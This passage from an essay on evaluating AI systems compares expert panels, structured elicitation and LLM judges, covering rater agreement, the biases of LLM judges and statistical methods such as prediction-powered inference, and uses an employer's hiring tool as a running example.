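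Two of the studies deal with suicide, and they found very different levels of agreement between clinicians. In the study that found agreement of 0.77, clinicians sorted whole conversations into described categories such as "High Potential for Harm", while Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists rated single replies on eight five-point scales. The studies differed in too many other ways to say that this explains the gap, and neither one on its own shows whether clinicians can agree about suicide.

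### Formulas against clinicians

Psychologists have compared experts with formulas since the 1950s, and the experts have usually been less accurate. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing how well people, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical models predicted outcomes such as academic success or violent behaviour. Kahneman and Klein report that the models were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

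Later reviews covered many more studies. Grove and Meehl drew on 136 of them in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and concluded that the formula was "almost invariably equal to or superior". The meta-analysis *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found formulas about 10 per cent more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis. In the rest they had no substantial advantage, but when a formula and an expert are about equally accurate, the formula is still preferable if it costs less.

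A 1970 experiment by Lewis Goldberg suggests one reason. He had 29 clinicians diagnose patients from their scores on 11 scales of a personality test. He then fitted a formula to each clinician's diagnoses and compared the two on new cases. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician. It used no information that the clinician lacked, but it always produced the same diagnosis from the same scores. In the earlier model, where a score is quality plus bias plus random error, the formula removed the clinician's random error but kept the bias.

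This evidence mainly casts doubt on how well experts weigh considerations against each other. It is much weaker evidence about how well they choose which considerations matter or notice something new, and people often did that work for the formulas. Grove and Meehl include interviewers' ratings among the data that a formula can combine. An employer could divide the work of assessing the hiring tool in the same way, by having the panel rate each consideration separately and agree on the weights in advance, then using a spreadsheet to combine the ratings for each new version.

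### When experience makes an expert

A defender of P5 can reply that these studies concern repeated predictions whose outcomes can be checked. Testing a formula against clinicians takes many cases with known results, and nobody has records of several hundred towns where every large employer bought the same hiring tool. That is a good reason not to assume that a formula would judge societal impact better than the panel, but the lack of known outcomes also means that nobody can show the panel judges it well.

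Kahneman and Klein propose judging experts without such a comparison, by asking whether the environment is predictable enough for anyone to learn its patterns and whether the expert has had the chance to learn them. Klein had spent much of his career studying the successes of expert intuition and Kahneman its failures, and they were surprised to agree on most points. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that learning requires immediate and accurate feedback. Firefighters get such feedback because they soon see whether a building that looked about to collapse does, but people who forecast political events decades ahead don't get it.

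An expert's confidence is a poor guide to the accuracy of their judgement. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he still felt just as sure about each new candidate. A recruiter who never learns how her hires performed is in much the same position.

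Only some judgements of societal impact meet these conditions. An employment lawyer learns which complaints succeed, and a disability organisation soon hears from members who could not complete an online form. But nobody has had repeated practice at forecasting how a shared hiring tool affects a town, and the feedback would take years and still not show what would have happened without the tool. The employer should therefore take the lawyer's view of a discrimination claim more seriously than anyone's forecast for the local job market, including the lawyer's. A professional qualification doesn't guarantee good feedback. A psychiatrist in the study by Jafari and colleagues said that psychiatrists are only 54 per cent accurate at predicting suicide risk.

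Deciding whether faster replies make up for fewer interviews means setting a standard, not making a forecast, so feedback cannot train someone to get it right.

### Structured elicitation

When there is no substitute for a forecast, analysts can collect it carefully through structured elicitation. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces this practice to the Delphi method of the 1960s. In each round, experts privately give their estimates and reasons, a facilitator circulates these without names, and everyone may then revise. Anonymity should make it easier to contradict a famous colleague and less embarrassing to change one's mind.

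Roger Cooke's method, from 1991, gives more weight to experts who have shown that they estimate well. The experts first answer calibration questions whose answers only the analyst knows. If an expert gives ranges that she is 90 per cent sure of, about nine in ten should contain the true value. An expert whose ranges contain it only four times in ten is overconfident and gets little weight, as does an expert whose ranges are so wide that they almost always contain the true value. Suppose three experts put the chance of some harm at 10, 30 and 50 per cent. Equal weights give a combined estimate of 30 per cent, while weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give 20 per cent. The method depends on calibration questions that resemble the real one, and these are hard to find for a technology with a short history.

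Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used a modified Delphi procedure to estimate how much AI could help criminals who attack small and medium-sized companies with ransomware. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The basic model is a product of four factors:

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

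The chance of success was itself broken into a chain of steps, which gave the experts ten items to estimate in total. For each item, at each of five levels of AI capability, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between these. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, explains that this format is meant to reduce overconfidence. Each expert gave up to 50 sets of answers. The experts then discussed each other's reasoning in an online workshop and estimated again. Murray and colleagues say the process takes weeks or months.

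The experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, differed far more than their estimates of probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 1. Because the four factors are multiplied together, if one expert's estimate of each is double another's, the first expert's estimate of yearly harm is 16 times as high. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline for attackers without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

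Murray and colleagues did not weight the experts by performance, but they did check whether experts expressed more uncertainty, by giving wider ranges, when they were further from the group's average. The correlations between distance and width ran from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts did this and others hardly did. Even a high correlation would not show that anyone was right, because the whole group could be wrong. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think they are worth publishing because they show where the experts disagree. This seems right, since two experts who both write "high risk" may be a factor of 16 apart without knowing it.

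*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop where participants questioned whether expert elicitation works for subjects as new and technical as AI, since few people know both AI development and the field at risk.

### Mistakes and differences of principle

Discussion between experts helps when they disagree because one of them has overlooked something, but it helps less when they disagree about what a good outcome is.

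One test of reliability is whether experts agree with themselves. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports that annotators who were given some questions twice repeated their own grade 82 per cent of the time. The other 18 per cent can hardly reflect a difference of values, because the same person gave both grades. The study also found disagreement caused by unclear wording, which a clearer rubric might fix. When asked whether outputs stayed within the scope of the task, one annotator marked down 1 output out of 30 and another marked down 13, because they read the criterion differently.

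The psychiatrists' disagreement looks different because it ran in a consistent direction, even though they had spent 90 minutes practising with the rubric together. They differed most on whether a response was clear enough about the limits of an AI system. Of the 170 responses that psychiatrist A scored 4 out of 5 on this factor, psychiatrist C gave 163 a score of 2. In interviews, C explained that they gave a high score only if the response told users outright that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both positions are reasonable, and neither psychiatrist had misread the responses.

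The usual remedy for disagreement is to average more ratings. If R is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of n raters is

Rₙ = nR/(1 + (n − 1)R)

The psychiatrists' R was 0.27 over all factors and 0.087 for the factor about limits. To reach 0.75, which Jafari and colleagues count as excellent, an evaluator would need to average the ratings of nine psychiatrists for every response, or 32 for the factor about limits. Even then, averaging A's 4 and C's 2 gives a 3, which follows neither one's standard. Jafari and colleagues therefore call averaging a policy choice, and they recommend reporting each expert's ratings separately and asking experts to state their approach beforehand.

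Three psychiatrists trained in the US can't represent their profession. Each also rated every response only once, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement came from individual raters being inconsistent. The rubric may have increased the disagreement by combining separate questions in one score. The psychiatrists could instead have judged separately whether a response says it comes from an AI and whether it suggests professional help. They would probably have agreed on both, and a program could check the first in many cases. They would still have disagreed about whether a response must do both, but separate scores would have made it clear that this was their only disagreement.

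### What affected people know

People other than professionals also have relevant knowledge. Jafari and colleagues mention patients, carers, peer supporters and community health workers, who may judge an AI response by different standards because they have had different experiences of care. An applicant who uses a screen reader finds out within minutes that an online form doesn't work. Fast, accurate feedback of this kind builds expertise, and she needs no qualification to get it. But she can't tell from her own case how many other people gave up, or whether the tool rejected her because of a career gap, though someone with access to the records may be able to.

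Calling her an expert on application forms would support one half of P5 but seems to weaken the other. If everyone with relevant knowledge is an expert, it is almost true by definition that only experts can assess societal impact. But rejected applicants are then experts too, and they are not scarce, and most of them charge less than an employment lawyer.

Affected people also have a claim to be consulted because they bear the consequences, regardless of what they know. Psychiatrist C's strict standard might stop some users from relying too much on a chatbot, but it might also drive away people who have no other support. Training in psychiatry helps to predict how often each will happen, but it gives psychiatrists no special authority to decide which matters more. Consulting more groups won't necessarily make that decision easier, and Jafari and colleagues expect it to bring out further disagreement.

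### Independence and payment

Even a well-trained expert may be inclined to please whoever hired her. Singapore's pilot required the tester to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application. But according to the AI Verify Foundation, each deployer decided which risks mattered most, and some deployers and testers had found each other without the organisers' help. A tester can therefore have little say in which risks are measured, even if it measures them independently. The organisers also did not ask to see the test results. This probably made companies more willing to take part, but the organisers could not check whether a tester had been too lenient.

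Expert judgements can still be useful when a developer pays for them. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI paid professionals to compare pieces of work without telling them whether a person or a model had produced each one. The professionals agreed with one another 71 per cent of the time, and the model they rated highest was a competitor's, Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the source worked only partly, since some models have a recognisable style. It is also harder in an impact assessment, where the panel has to know whose system it is discussing.

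Independence matters for the arithmetic of a panel too. If each expert's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the error in the average of n experts is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging the judgements of nine experts cuts the error variance to a ninth of a single expert's if their errors are uncorrelated. If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, the variance falls only to about 0.38 of a single expert's, which is a smaller reduction than three independent experts would give. Experts who trained together, or who all hope for more work from the same client, are likely to make similar mistakes. An employer who wants a second opinion on a hiring tool may therefore learn more from one expert chosen by the applicants' representatives than from several more recommended by the vendor.

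## Language models as judges of quality

An employer that turns down 20,000 applicants a year sends more rejection letters than any panel will read. An LLM judge could grade them all overnight on whether each letter gives a reason, whether an applicant would understand it, and whether it suggests that the applicant was too old for the job. According to P5, only expert judgement can assess open-ended properties like these. The claim that no other method can do so is easier to test than the rest of the premise, because researchers can give the same outputs to experts and to a language model and compare the verdicts.

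Before language models could grade free text, computers scored it with metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which date from the early 2000s and count the words and short phrases that a text shares with a reference text. A letter that says "we have chosen another candidate" would score badly against one that says "your application was unsuccessful", because the two share almost no words even though they tell the applicant the same thing. *QQJ* (Veysi, Shamsinejadbabaki and colleagues, 2026) found that scores of this kind had a correlation of 0.31 with experts' ratings of generated texts, compared with about 0.6 for ordinary LLM judges and 0.78 for one calibrated on experts' grades. The paper describes the experiment only briefly, so the order of the three is more believable than the exact figures.

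### How to build an LLM judge

The builder must first decide what the judge should grade. "Is this a good letter?" is too broad, so the employer might start with whether the letter explains the decision. The judge can compare two letters and pick the better one, or score a single letter against a rubric. A comparison needs two letters for the same applicant, and the better of the two may still be bad. A rubric might give 0 points to a letter that states no reason, 1 to a letter whose reason would fit any applicant, and 2 to a letter whose reason is based on this application.

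The prompt, which tells the model what to do, contains the rubric, the application, the letter and the format for the verdict. Builders often ask for a written justification before the verdict and tend to set the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero.

A prompt may produce sensible-looking verdicts that measure the wrong thing, so the builder needs examples graded by experts. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes this stage for judges that assess how AI systems report the news. The team interviewed senior experts about particular AI-written answers, asking what each had noticed and what would have changed their verdict. They used the interviews to draft standards, which other experts then applied independently. Where the experts kept disagreeing, the team looked for ambiguous wording and revised it, aiming for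 an alpha of at least 0.67.

The experts' final labels form what Goldfarb and colleagues call a gold set. The builder uses part of this set to adjust the judge, rerunning the judge and reading its reasoning after each change, and holds back the rest for a final check. The standards stay fixed during this stage so that the builder cannot raise the judge's agreement with the experts by changing what the experts had meant. The builder stops when agreement no longer improves or matches the level among the experts themselves. Ordinary code handles any step that needs no judgement, such as adding up points.

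The judge also needs checking after it goes into service, because a new version of the hiring tool may write letters unlike any in the gold set, and the judge itself can change when its provider replaces the underlying model. In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that grading criteria developed with one model worked less well when another model applied them. They advise builders to repeat the calibration when switching to a newer model.

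Practice is often less rigorous than this. For *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine researchers and practitioners about evaluating AI-written explanations. Those in industry said automated judges were almost always the default for open-ended text because human grading took too long. One said they usually looked at a sample of the results, "which is not very satisfactory".

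### How closely judges match experts

Work on OpenAI's GDPval is hard to judge because its 1,320 tasks come from the work of professionals in 44 occupations and take an experienced person seven hours on average. Experts compared human and AI work blind on 220 of the tasks, and each comparison took over an hour. At nine comparisons per task, that is about 2,000 hours for every model, or a year of one person's full-time work. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore also built an automated grader from GPT-5. It agreed with the experts 65.7 per cent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8 per cent of the time.

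The five-point gap is larger than it looks, because a grader that called every comparison a tie would still get an agreement score of at least 50 per cent. A verdict counts as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if it prefers the professional's and 0.5 for a tie, and the agreement between two verdicts is 1 minus the difference between them. The automated grader scored 15.7 points above 50 per cent and a second expert scored 20.8 points above it, so by this measure the automated grader achieved about three quarters of the second expert's improvement over always calling a tie.

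These figures leave out 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader could not handle reliably, for example because it had no internet access. The grader also agreed less with the experts on work by strong OpenAI models, which are related to it. Agreement, both between the grader and experts and among experts, was highest for weak models because their work is easy to tell from a professional's. As models improve, more comparisons will be close, and both the grader and the experts will probably become less reliable. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and don't regard the grader as a full substitute.

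More recent models have not closed the gap on preference. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and collected about 541,000 verdicts. On MT-Bench, where people had chosen the better of two chatbot answers, kappa ranged from 0.38 for the weakest judge to 0.51 for the strongest. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. The best judges therefore recognise correct answers very well but predict which of two answers people will like only moderately well. Human experts also agree more about correctness than about tone.

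Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth as a judge on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, so an employer can't rely on somebody else's ranking to choose a model to judge its letters.

Norman and colleagues warn that a judge with 85 per cent agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of only about 0.48. They attribute the difference to chance, but chance can't explain all of it, since the same agreement on evenly split verdicts gives a kappa of 0.70, as in the earlier example. The percentage leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. If so, much of the drop comes from judges picking a winner where people saw none, a weakness that the 85 per cent figure doesn't measure.

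### Cheaper than whom?

In a RAND report, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 grade 47 school essays, which took ten seconds and cost $0.19. Human graders took five hours and cost $300. The model was also more accurate, with scores that were on average about 3 percentage points closer to the correct ones. On 48 answers to biology questions it was 1.5 points closer, a difference that could be due to chance.

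The human graders in this comparison were non-experts. Three administrative assistants graded the essays, and three research assistants with at most introductory college biology graded the biology answers. The "correct" scores came from earlier grading by experienced essay graders and biologists with doctorates, and the $0.19 doesn't include the cost of that work. The study supports using a model judge in place of untrained graders, but it can't show that a model judge does as well as an expert, because it treats the experts' scores as correct.

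Dev and colleagues compared five prompting methods on four sets of responses. Their main finding was that the simplest method, which puts the experts' rubric and the response into one prompt, usually worked best. They also had a language model rewrite the rubric to make it clearer and more detailed. This made little difference on the essays, but on a set of replies to harmful requests, GPT-4.1's average error rose from 10 to 44 per cent of the scale. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may handle elaborate instructions better.

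### How much expert input a judge needs

Many developers have no experts available, only users who click thumbs up or thumbs down. Ryan and colleagues designed AutoMetrics for these developers. A language model proposes criteria that might explain the ratings, and a program adds candidates from a bank of 48 existing metrics. A regression then selects the few that best predict the ratings and gives each a weight.

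Ryan and colleagues measure success by Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two graders put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For product descriptions, tau rose from 0.27 with an ordinary LLM judge to 0.38. Ignoring ties, the share of pairs ordered as people ordered them rose from 64 to 69 per cent. For suggestions that programmers could accept or reject, tau rose from 0.03 to 0.15, and 0.15 corresponds to agreement on 57 per cent of pairs.

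Performance levelled off at about 80 rated examples. This is encouraging for anyone on a small budget, since an expert could grade 80 letters in a day or two. For the code suggestions, however, more examples stopped helping when performance was still not far above chance.

Goldfarb and colleagues tested what experts add. Their calibrated judge sorts each source cited in an AI answer into one of six types, such as scholarly or commercial, and flags state-controlled outlets. For comparison, they gave two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, a short description of the task and some example answers, and let them write their own rubrics and revise them once. The calibrated judge also ran on Claude Code, so the first two columns use the same system.

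| Agreement with experts on | Claude Code with expert standards | Claude Code alone | Codex alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sources are bad (kappa) | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Ranking of sources (correlation) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Ranking of whole answers by their sources (correlation) | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average error in an answer's score out of 100 | 12.8 | 28.9 | 27.6 |

The comparison somewhat favours the calibrated judge. The experts had their own definition of a bad source, which included anything commercial or informal, and nobody told the two agents what it was. A human expert from another organisation might have guessed it wrongly too. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the written standards from that of the calibration. All the researchers work for or with Forum AI, a company that builds such judges, so an independent replication would be useful. Even the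 calibrated judge had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts on whole answers, which news readers would care about more than any other measure.

Still, the difference between 0.79 and 0.03 is too large to attribute to the company's interests. Once experts had made their standard explicit, a machine could apply it to new cases about as they did, but a capable model did not arrive at the same standard on its own. The "only" in P5 therefore looks false for grading large numbers of outputs, but it holds up better for deciding what the grades should mean.

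### Order, length and family

The best-known fault of LLM judges is that their verdict can depend on which answer comes first. Norman and colleagues tested for this by showing each pair in both orders, so that a judge without this bias would pick the first position half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was within half a percentage point of that, GPT-5.4 was 8 points away, and Qwen 3 8B, a small model, was 19 points away. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the problem nearly vanishes when a model reasons at length before it answers. However, that study seems to concern answering questions, and reasoning is a less reliable remedy for judges. Norman and colleagues expected three reasoning models to stay within 5 points of an even split, but only one did.

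A good result on one task doesn't carry over to another either. In Norman and colleagues' test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4 points from an even split. But when it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), its verdict changed with their order in 908 cases, and in 794 of those it picked whichever summary came second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such cases on the same material.

The usual remedy for position bias, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends, is to run each comparison in both orders and record a tie if the winner changes. This doubles the number of judgements and can discard a lot of information. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested judges from four families of older open-weight models and found that the winner changed in 55 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random choice. More than half of the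 comparisons therefore ended as ties, including some in which one answer was probably better.

Judges' bias towards long answers is a smaller problem than it used to be, or at least a less visible one. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the length of an answer and the verdict for any of their 21 judges, although studies from 2023 had found a strong preference for long answers. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that when people had called a tie but the judge picked a winner, it chose the longer answer 69 per cent of the time. The two results are compatible, because a slight preference for length can decide between answers of about equal quality but has little effect when one is clearly better. *PRIMEAPE*'s judges also included older models, such as GPT-4o-mini, which had one of the strongest preferences for length.

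Judges also favour text from models in their own family. This bias is hard to measure because those models' answers may actually be better. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared the support that different judges gave to the same family's answers. Qwen's answers received 62 per cent support from the Qwen judge and 54 per cent from the other three judges. Yi's answers received just under 50 per cent from the Yi judge and 42 per cent from the others. The bias was about 8 points in both cases, although the Yi judge supported its own family's answers less than half the time. Across the four families, the bias ranged from 3 to 8 points.

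Judges may prefer text from their own model family partly because it is familiar. Such text was about twice as predictable to them, per word, as text from other families, and when Awuni and colleagues allowed for this, the preference shrank by 61 per cent. Their models date from 2024, but *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) also found that all the judges it tested on images showed some preference for their own outputs. The preference was relatively strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro and weak in GPT-4o.

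A difference of a few points matters when the candidates are close. On one popular leaderboard, the typical gap between adjacent entries in the top ten was 1.1 points. An employer choosing between two hiring tools should at least find out which model writes each tool's letters, and use a judge from a model family that neither tool uses.

### Languages and local knowledge

Most of this evidence comes from English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews studies in other languages, many of which report poor results. In one, GPT-4o's agreement with people had a kappa of 0.42 on whether a text made assumptions about gender, but only 0.03 on its overall quality, and agreement was weaker still in some languages with little training data. In another, on summaries of legal decisions, the correlation with human ratings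 was close to 0.3 for concrete matters, such as whether the summary named the right articles of law, and 0.07 for clarity and coherence.

GPT-4o is from 2024, and current models are probably better in most languages. To check this, a builder needs experts who speak the language, and they may be hard to find where the judge is weakest. Not every fault gets worse there, though. In *PRIMEAPE*, the order of the answers mattered about half as much in Urdu as in English, and when people rated two answers as equal, the judge's preference for the longer one was strong in Spanish and slight in Yoruba.

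The review also finds that model judges understand cultural common sense less well than people do. A model may never have learned which remark about religion will offend people in Malaysia, and a builder can partly make up for that by including this information in the rubric. Other facts are not in any text that the judge receives. For example, a judge would give full marks for courtesy to a letter that promises to keep an application on file, even if the recruiter knows that nobody ever looks at the file.

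The same goes for most of the tool's societal impact. The 20,000 letters contain no information about people who never applied. Somebody would have to collect that information before the judge could help to sort it.

### What agreement proves

Suppose that ten letters in every 1,000 contain something seriously wrong, such as a hint that the applicant's disability counted against her. Experts have found all ten, and the employer tries out two judges:

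| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious letters flagged, out of 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Harmless letters flagged, out of 990 | 0 | 32 |
| Agreement with experts | 99% | 96.6% |

Judge A passes everything and has the higher agreement. Judge B would be far more useful, since a lawyer could read the 40 letters it flags in an afternoon and find eight of the ten bad ones. For rare failures the employer needs to know the judge's recall, and measuring it requires a gold set with enough failures. A random sample of 80 letters has a 45 per cent chance of containing none. A judge that catches eight out of ten failures might still have a true recall anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent. Goldfarb and colleagues deal with this by including more examples of the rarer categories. Their judge was still a little weaker on those categories. Its score on types of source, which combines precision and recall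 and can reach 1, was 0.81 when common types counted for more and 0.75 when all six counted equally.

Average agreement also depends on how many of the cases are misleading. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges on answers to questions about images. The more informative answer was wrong in 32 per cent of the cases, and the judges' accuracy was above 65 per cent. When the researchers raised the share of these misleading cases to half, accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing. The same judges had already been getting most of the misleading cases wrong, but their results on the easier cases had kept the average up. A company's judge could fail in the same way if a new model writes more detailed and more confident mistakes.

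It is also unclear how much agreement to ask for. Imagine that every verdict is either right or wrong, and that experts make mistakes independently. If each expert is right with probability a, two of them agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

Agreement of 71 per cent implies that a is about 0.82. A perfect judge would then agree with any single expert only 82 per cent of the time, because the expert would be wrong in the other 18 per cent of cases. A judge may therefore disagree with experts because it is more accurate than they are. The formula assumes independence, so it does not account for a judge that agrees with experts because it repeats their mistakes. For example, a judge that learns from the recruiters' grades can also pick up their dislike of career gaps.

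When experts disagree on principle, no value of *a* describes them. A judge calibrated on the strictest psychiatrist's grades would fail many responses that a colleague would pass. Goldfarb and colleagues have a senior expert settle such disagreements and, if necessary, a larger group decide by majority vote. They acknowledge that a different panel might have set different targets. The judge will then apply the majority's view to every case, and nothing will show that a minority objected unless the builder keeps the separate grades.

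### Consistency and audits

Defenders of LLM judges can reply that human graders have all these weaknesses and are harder to check. An expert may read the three-hundredth letter of the day less carefully than the first. The annotators in the drug discovery study repeated their own grades only 82 per cent of the time. Earlier studies that Norman and colleagues cite found that LLM judges repeated their verdicts more than 95 per cent of the time at a temperature of zero, but as little as 70 per cent at a temperature of one.

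Auditors can also test a model judge in ways that no human expert would tolerate. They can give it the same letter fifty times, change only the applicant's name, or pad the text with empty sentences, and see whether the grade changes. In a similar test, Ryan and colleagues had a language model deliberately spoil outputs. Their automated graders gave the spoiled version a lower score in 81 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the task. Auditors can also pick any sample afterwards and ask the model to grade it again with reasons, although the stated reasons may not be what produced the verdict.

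This is a strong reply to anyone who rejects LLM judges for being imperfect, but consistency is evidence of reliability and only weak evidence of validity. In Norman and colleagues' study, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had a test-retest reliability above 0.95, yet they had the two strongest order biases of all 21 judges, so they consistently made the same mistake. Independent experts' errors partly cancel out, whereas a judge that everyone uses repeats its error in every letter.

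Being able to audit a judge also helps little unless somebody does it. Hossain and colleagues gave 16 researchers and practitioners two ways to review automated grades: a plain spreadsheet and an interactive display that linked each score to the evidence behind it. Participants found more suspect cases with the display, though some preferred the spreadsheet for examining one case at a time.

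## Dividing the work between machines and experts

Suppose the employer can afford 25 hours of an expert's time to check its rejection letters. At five minutes a letter, she can grade 300 of the 20,000. The LLM judge can grade all of them, but it makes mistakes, and nobody yet knows how many. The employer has to decide which letters the expert should read and how to combine her grades with the judge's.

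### Correcting the judge with a random sample

The simplest plan is to have her grade 300 letters chosen at random and to ignore the judge. The share she passes is then an unbiased estimate for the whole pile, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to get a more precise estimate from the same 300 grades. The judge grades a large set of letters, and both the judge and the expert grade the sample. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the estimate is

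judge's average on the large set + average of (expert − judge) on the sample

Say the judge passes 82 per cent of 10,000 letters. On a further 300, drawn at random from the same pile, the verdicts are:

| Share of the 300 letters | Expert passes | Expert fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 70% | 12% |
| Judge fails | 4% | 14% |

The judge passes 82 per cent of the sample and the expert passes 74 per cent. The average difference is therefore −8 points, and the corrected pass rate is 74 per cent. Because the judge's uncorrected figure of 82 per cent comes from 10,000 letters, its margin of error is less than one point, but it is still 8 points too high.

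The correction is useful when the sample is unusual, although here the expert's grades alone also give 74 per cent. Suppose the 300 letters happened to be better than average, and the judge passed 85 per cent of them and the expert 77 per cent. The expert's grades alone would then give an estimate of 77 per cent. But the judge passed only 82 per cent of the large set, which suggests that the sample was better than the rest, and the formula brings the estimate back to 74.

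With n letters in the sample and N in the large set, the standard error is

√(variance of (expert − judge)/n + variance of the judge's verdicts/N)

The first variance is 0.12 + 0.04 − 0.08², or 0.1536, and the second is 0.82 × 0.18, or 0.1476. The standard error is therefore about 2.3 points, compared with 2.5 for the 300 expert grades alone. An expert working without the judge would need to grade about 365 letters to reach 2.3 points, so the judge's 10,000 grades add about as much precision as 65 more expert grades.

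That is a poor return, and *PPI++*, a refinement from the same year, improves on it by giving the correction a weight, w. *PPI++* (2023) chooses a value between ignoring the judge (w = 0) and correcting in full (w = 1):

expert's average + w × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the sample)

In the example, the expert passes 85 per cent of the letters that the judge passes and 22 per cent of those that it fails. Each extra pass from the judge therefore adds only about 0.63 of a pass from the expert, so a full correction adjusts too much. The best weight is 0.61, slightly less than 0.63 because the judge's average on the large set has a small error. With this weight, the standard error falls to 2.1 points, and the judge's grades add as much precision as about 127 more grades from the expert would. At the invented prices used earlier, those 127 grades would cost about $3,200,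 while the judge's grades would cost about $200.

With a weaker judge, the unweighted estimate, which applies the full correction, can be worse than no correction. If the judge and the expert had the same pass rates but agreed on 76 per cent of the letters instead of 84, the standard error of the full correction would be 2.8 points. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition that in effect means the full correction helps only if the best weight is above about one half. The weight must also be estimated from the sample, so weighting is risky when the sample is very small. For normally distributed scores, the paper cites a result that weighting helps only if the correlation between judge and expert exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of grades. This threshold is 0.06 for 300 grades and 0.35 for ten.

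Survey statisticians have known the basic method for decades, and *Model-assisted estimation with a training subsample* (2026) identifies it as the difference estimator, published in 1976. It is related to double sampling, in which a surveyor makes quick estimates for many units and measures a few of them carefully. A forester, for example, might judge the timber in every tree by eye and then measure some of the trees. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang tried an equivalent method with older metrics such as BLEU in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018). The method cut costs by only 7 to 13 per cent, because those metrics predicted human ratings poorly.

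### When the correction fails

The method needs no assumption about how good the judge is, but it does need a representative sample. If the expert reads only letters that applicants complained about, the judge's errors on those letters can't be used to estimate its errors on the others. The same is true if she skips letters she finds hard to grade and doesn't report it. Song and colleagues point out that the average of her own grades would also be biased, so leaving out the judge would not help.

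The sample must also not have been used to build the judge. If the builder has already used the 300 grades to adjust the judge's rubric, the judge will do better on those letters than on the rest, and the correction will be too small. The employer can divide the grades between improving the judge and correcting it. The method of Ryan and colleagues uses about 80 grades to build a judge, which would leave 220 for the correction. In the example, this is worthwhile only if it raises the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the expert's from 0.55 to about 0.70. Alternatively, the employer can use every grade for both purposes by splitting the grades into several parts, building a version of the judge without each part in turn, and correcting each version with the part left out.

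Nor can the employer keep subtracting 8 points every month. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) works with the judge's two error rates instead. In the example, the judge passes 94.6 per cent of the letters that the expert would pass and 46.2 per cent of those that she would fail. If the hiring tool gets worse and the judge passes only 70 per cent of next month's letters, those rates imply a true pass rate of

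(70 − 46.2)/(94.6 − 46.2) = 49%

Subtracting 8 points would have given 62 per cent. But the error rates can change too, for instance if the new letters are bad in a way the judge rarely detects. A fresh random sample is the only way to find out whether they have.

### How many expert grades a judge can save

If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the expert's, machine grades can multiply the value of the expert's grades by at most

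1/(1 − ρ²)

In the example, ρ² is 0.31 and the maximum is 1.44. With unlimited machine grades, the 300 expert grades would therefore be worth 432, only five more than with 10,000 machine grades.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove a more general limit in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. They assume that every output is either good or bad, that the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict, and that experts grade a random sample. The estimate must be right on average whatever the judge's errors, and it may use only the grades, not the content of the outputs. They also assume that the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the system produces good outputs. This upper limit represents a judge that is no better at judging than the system is at its task. Under these conditions ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at best halve the number of expert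 grades needed.

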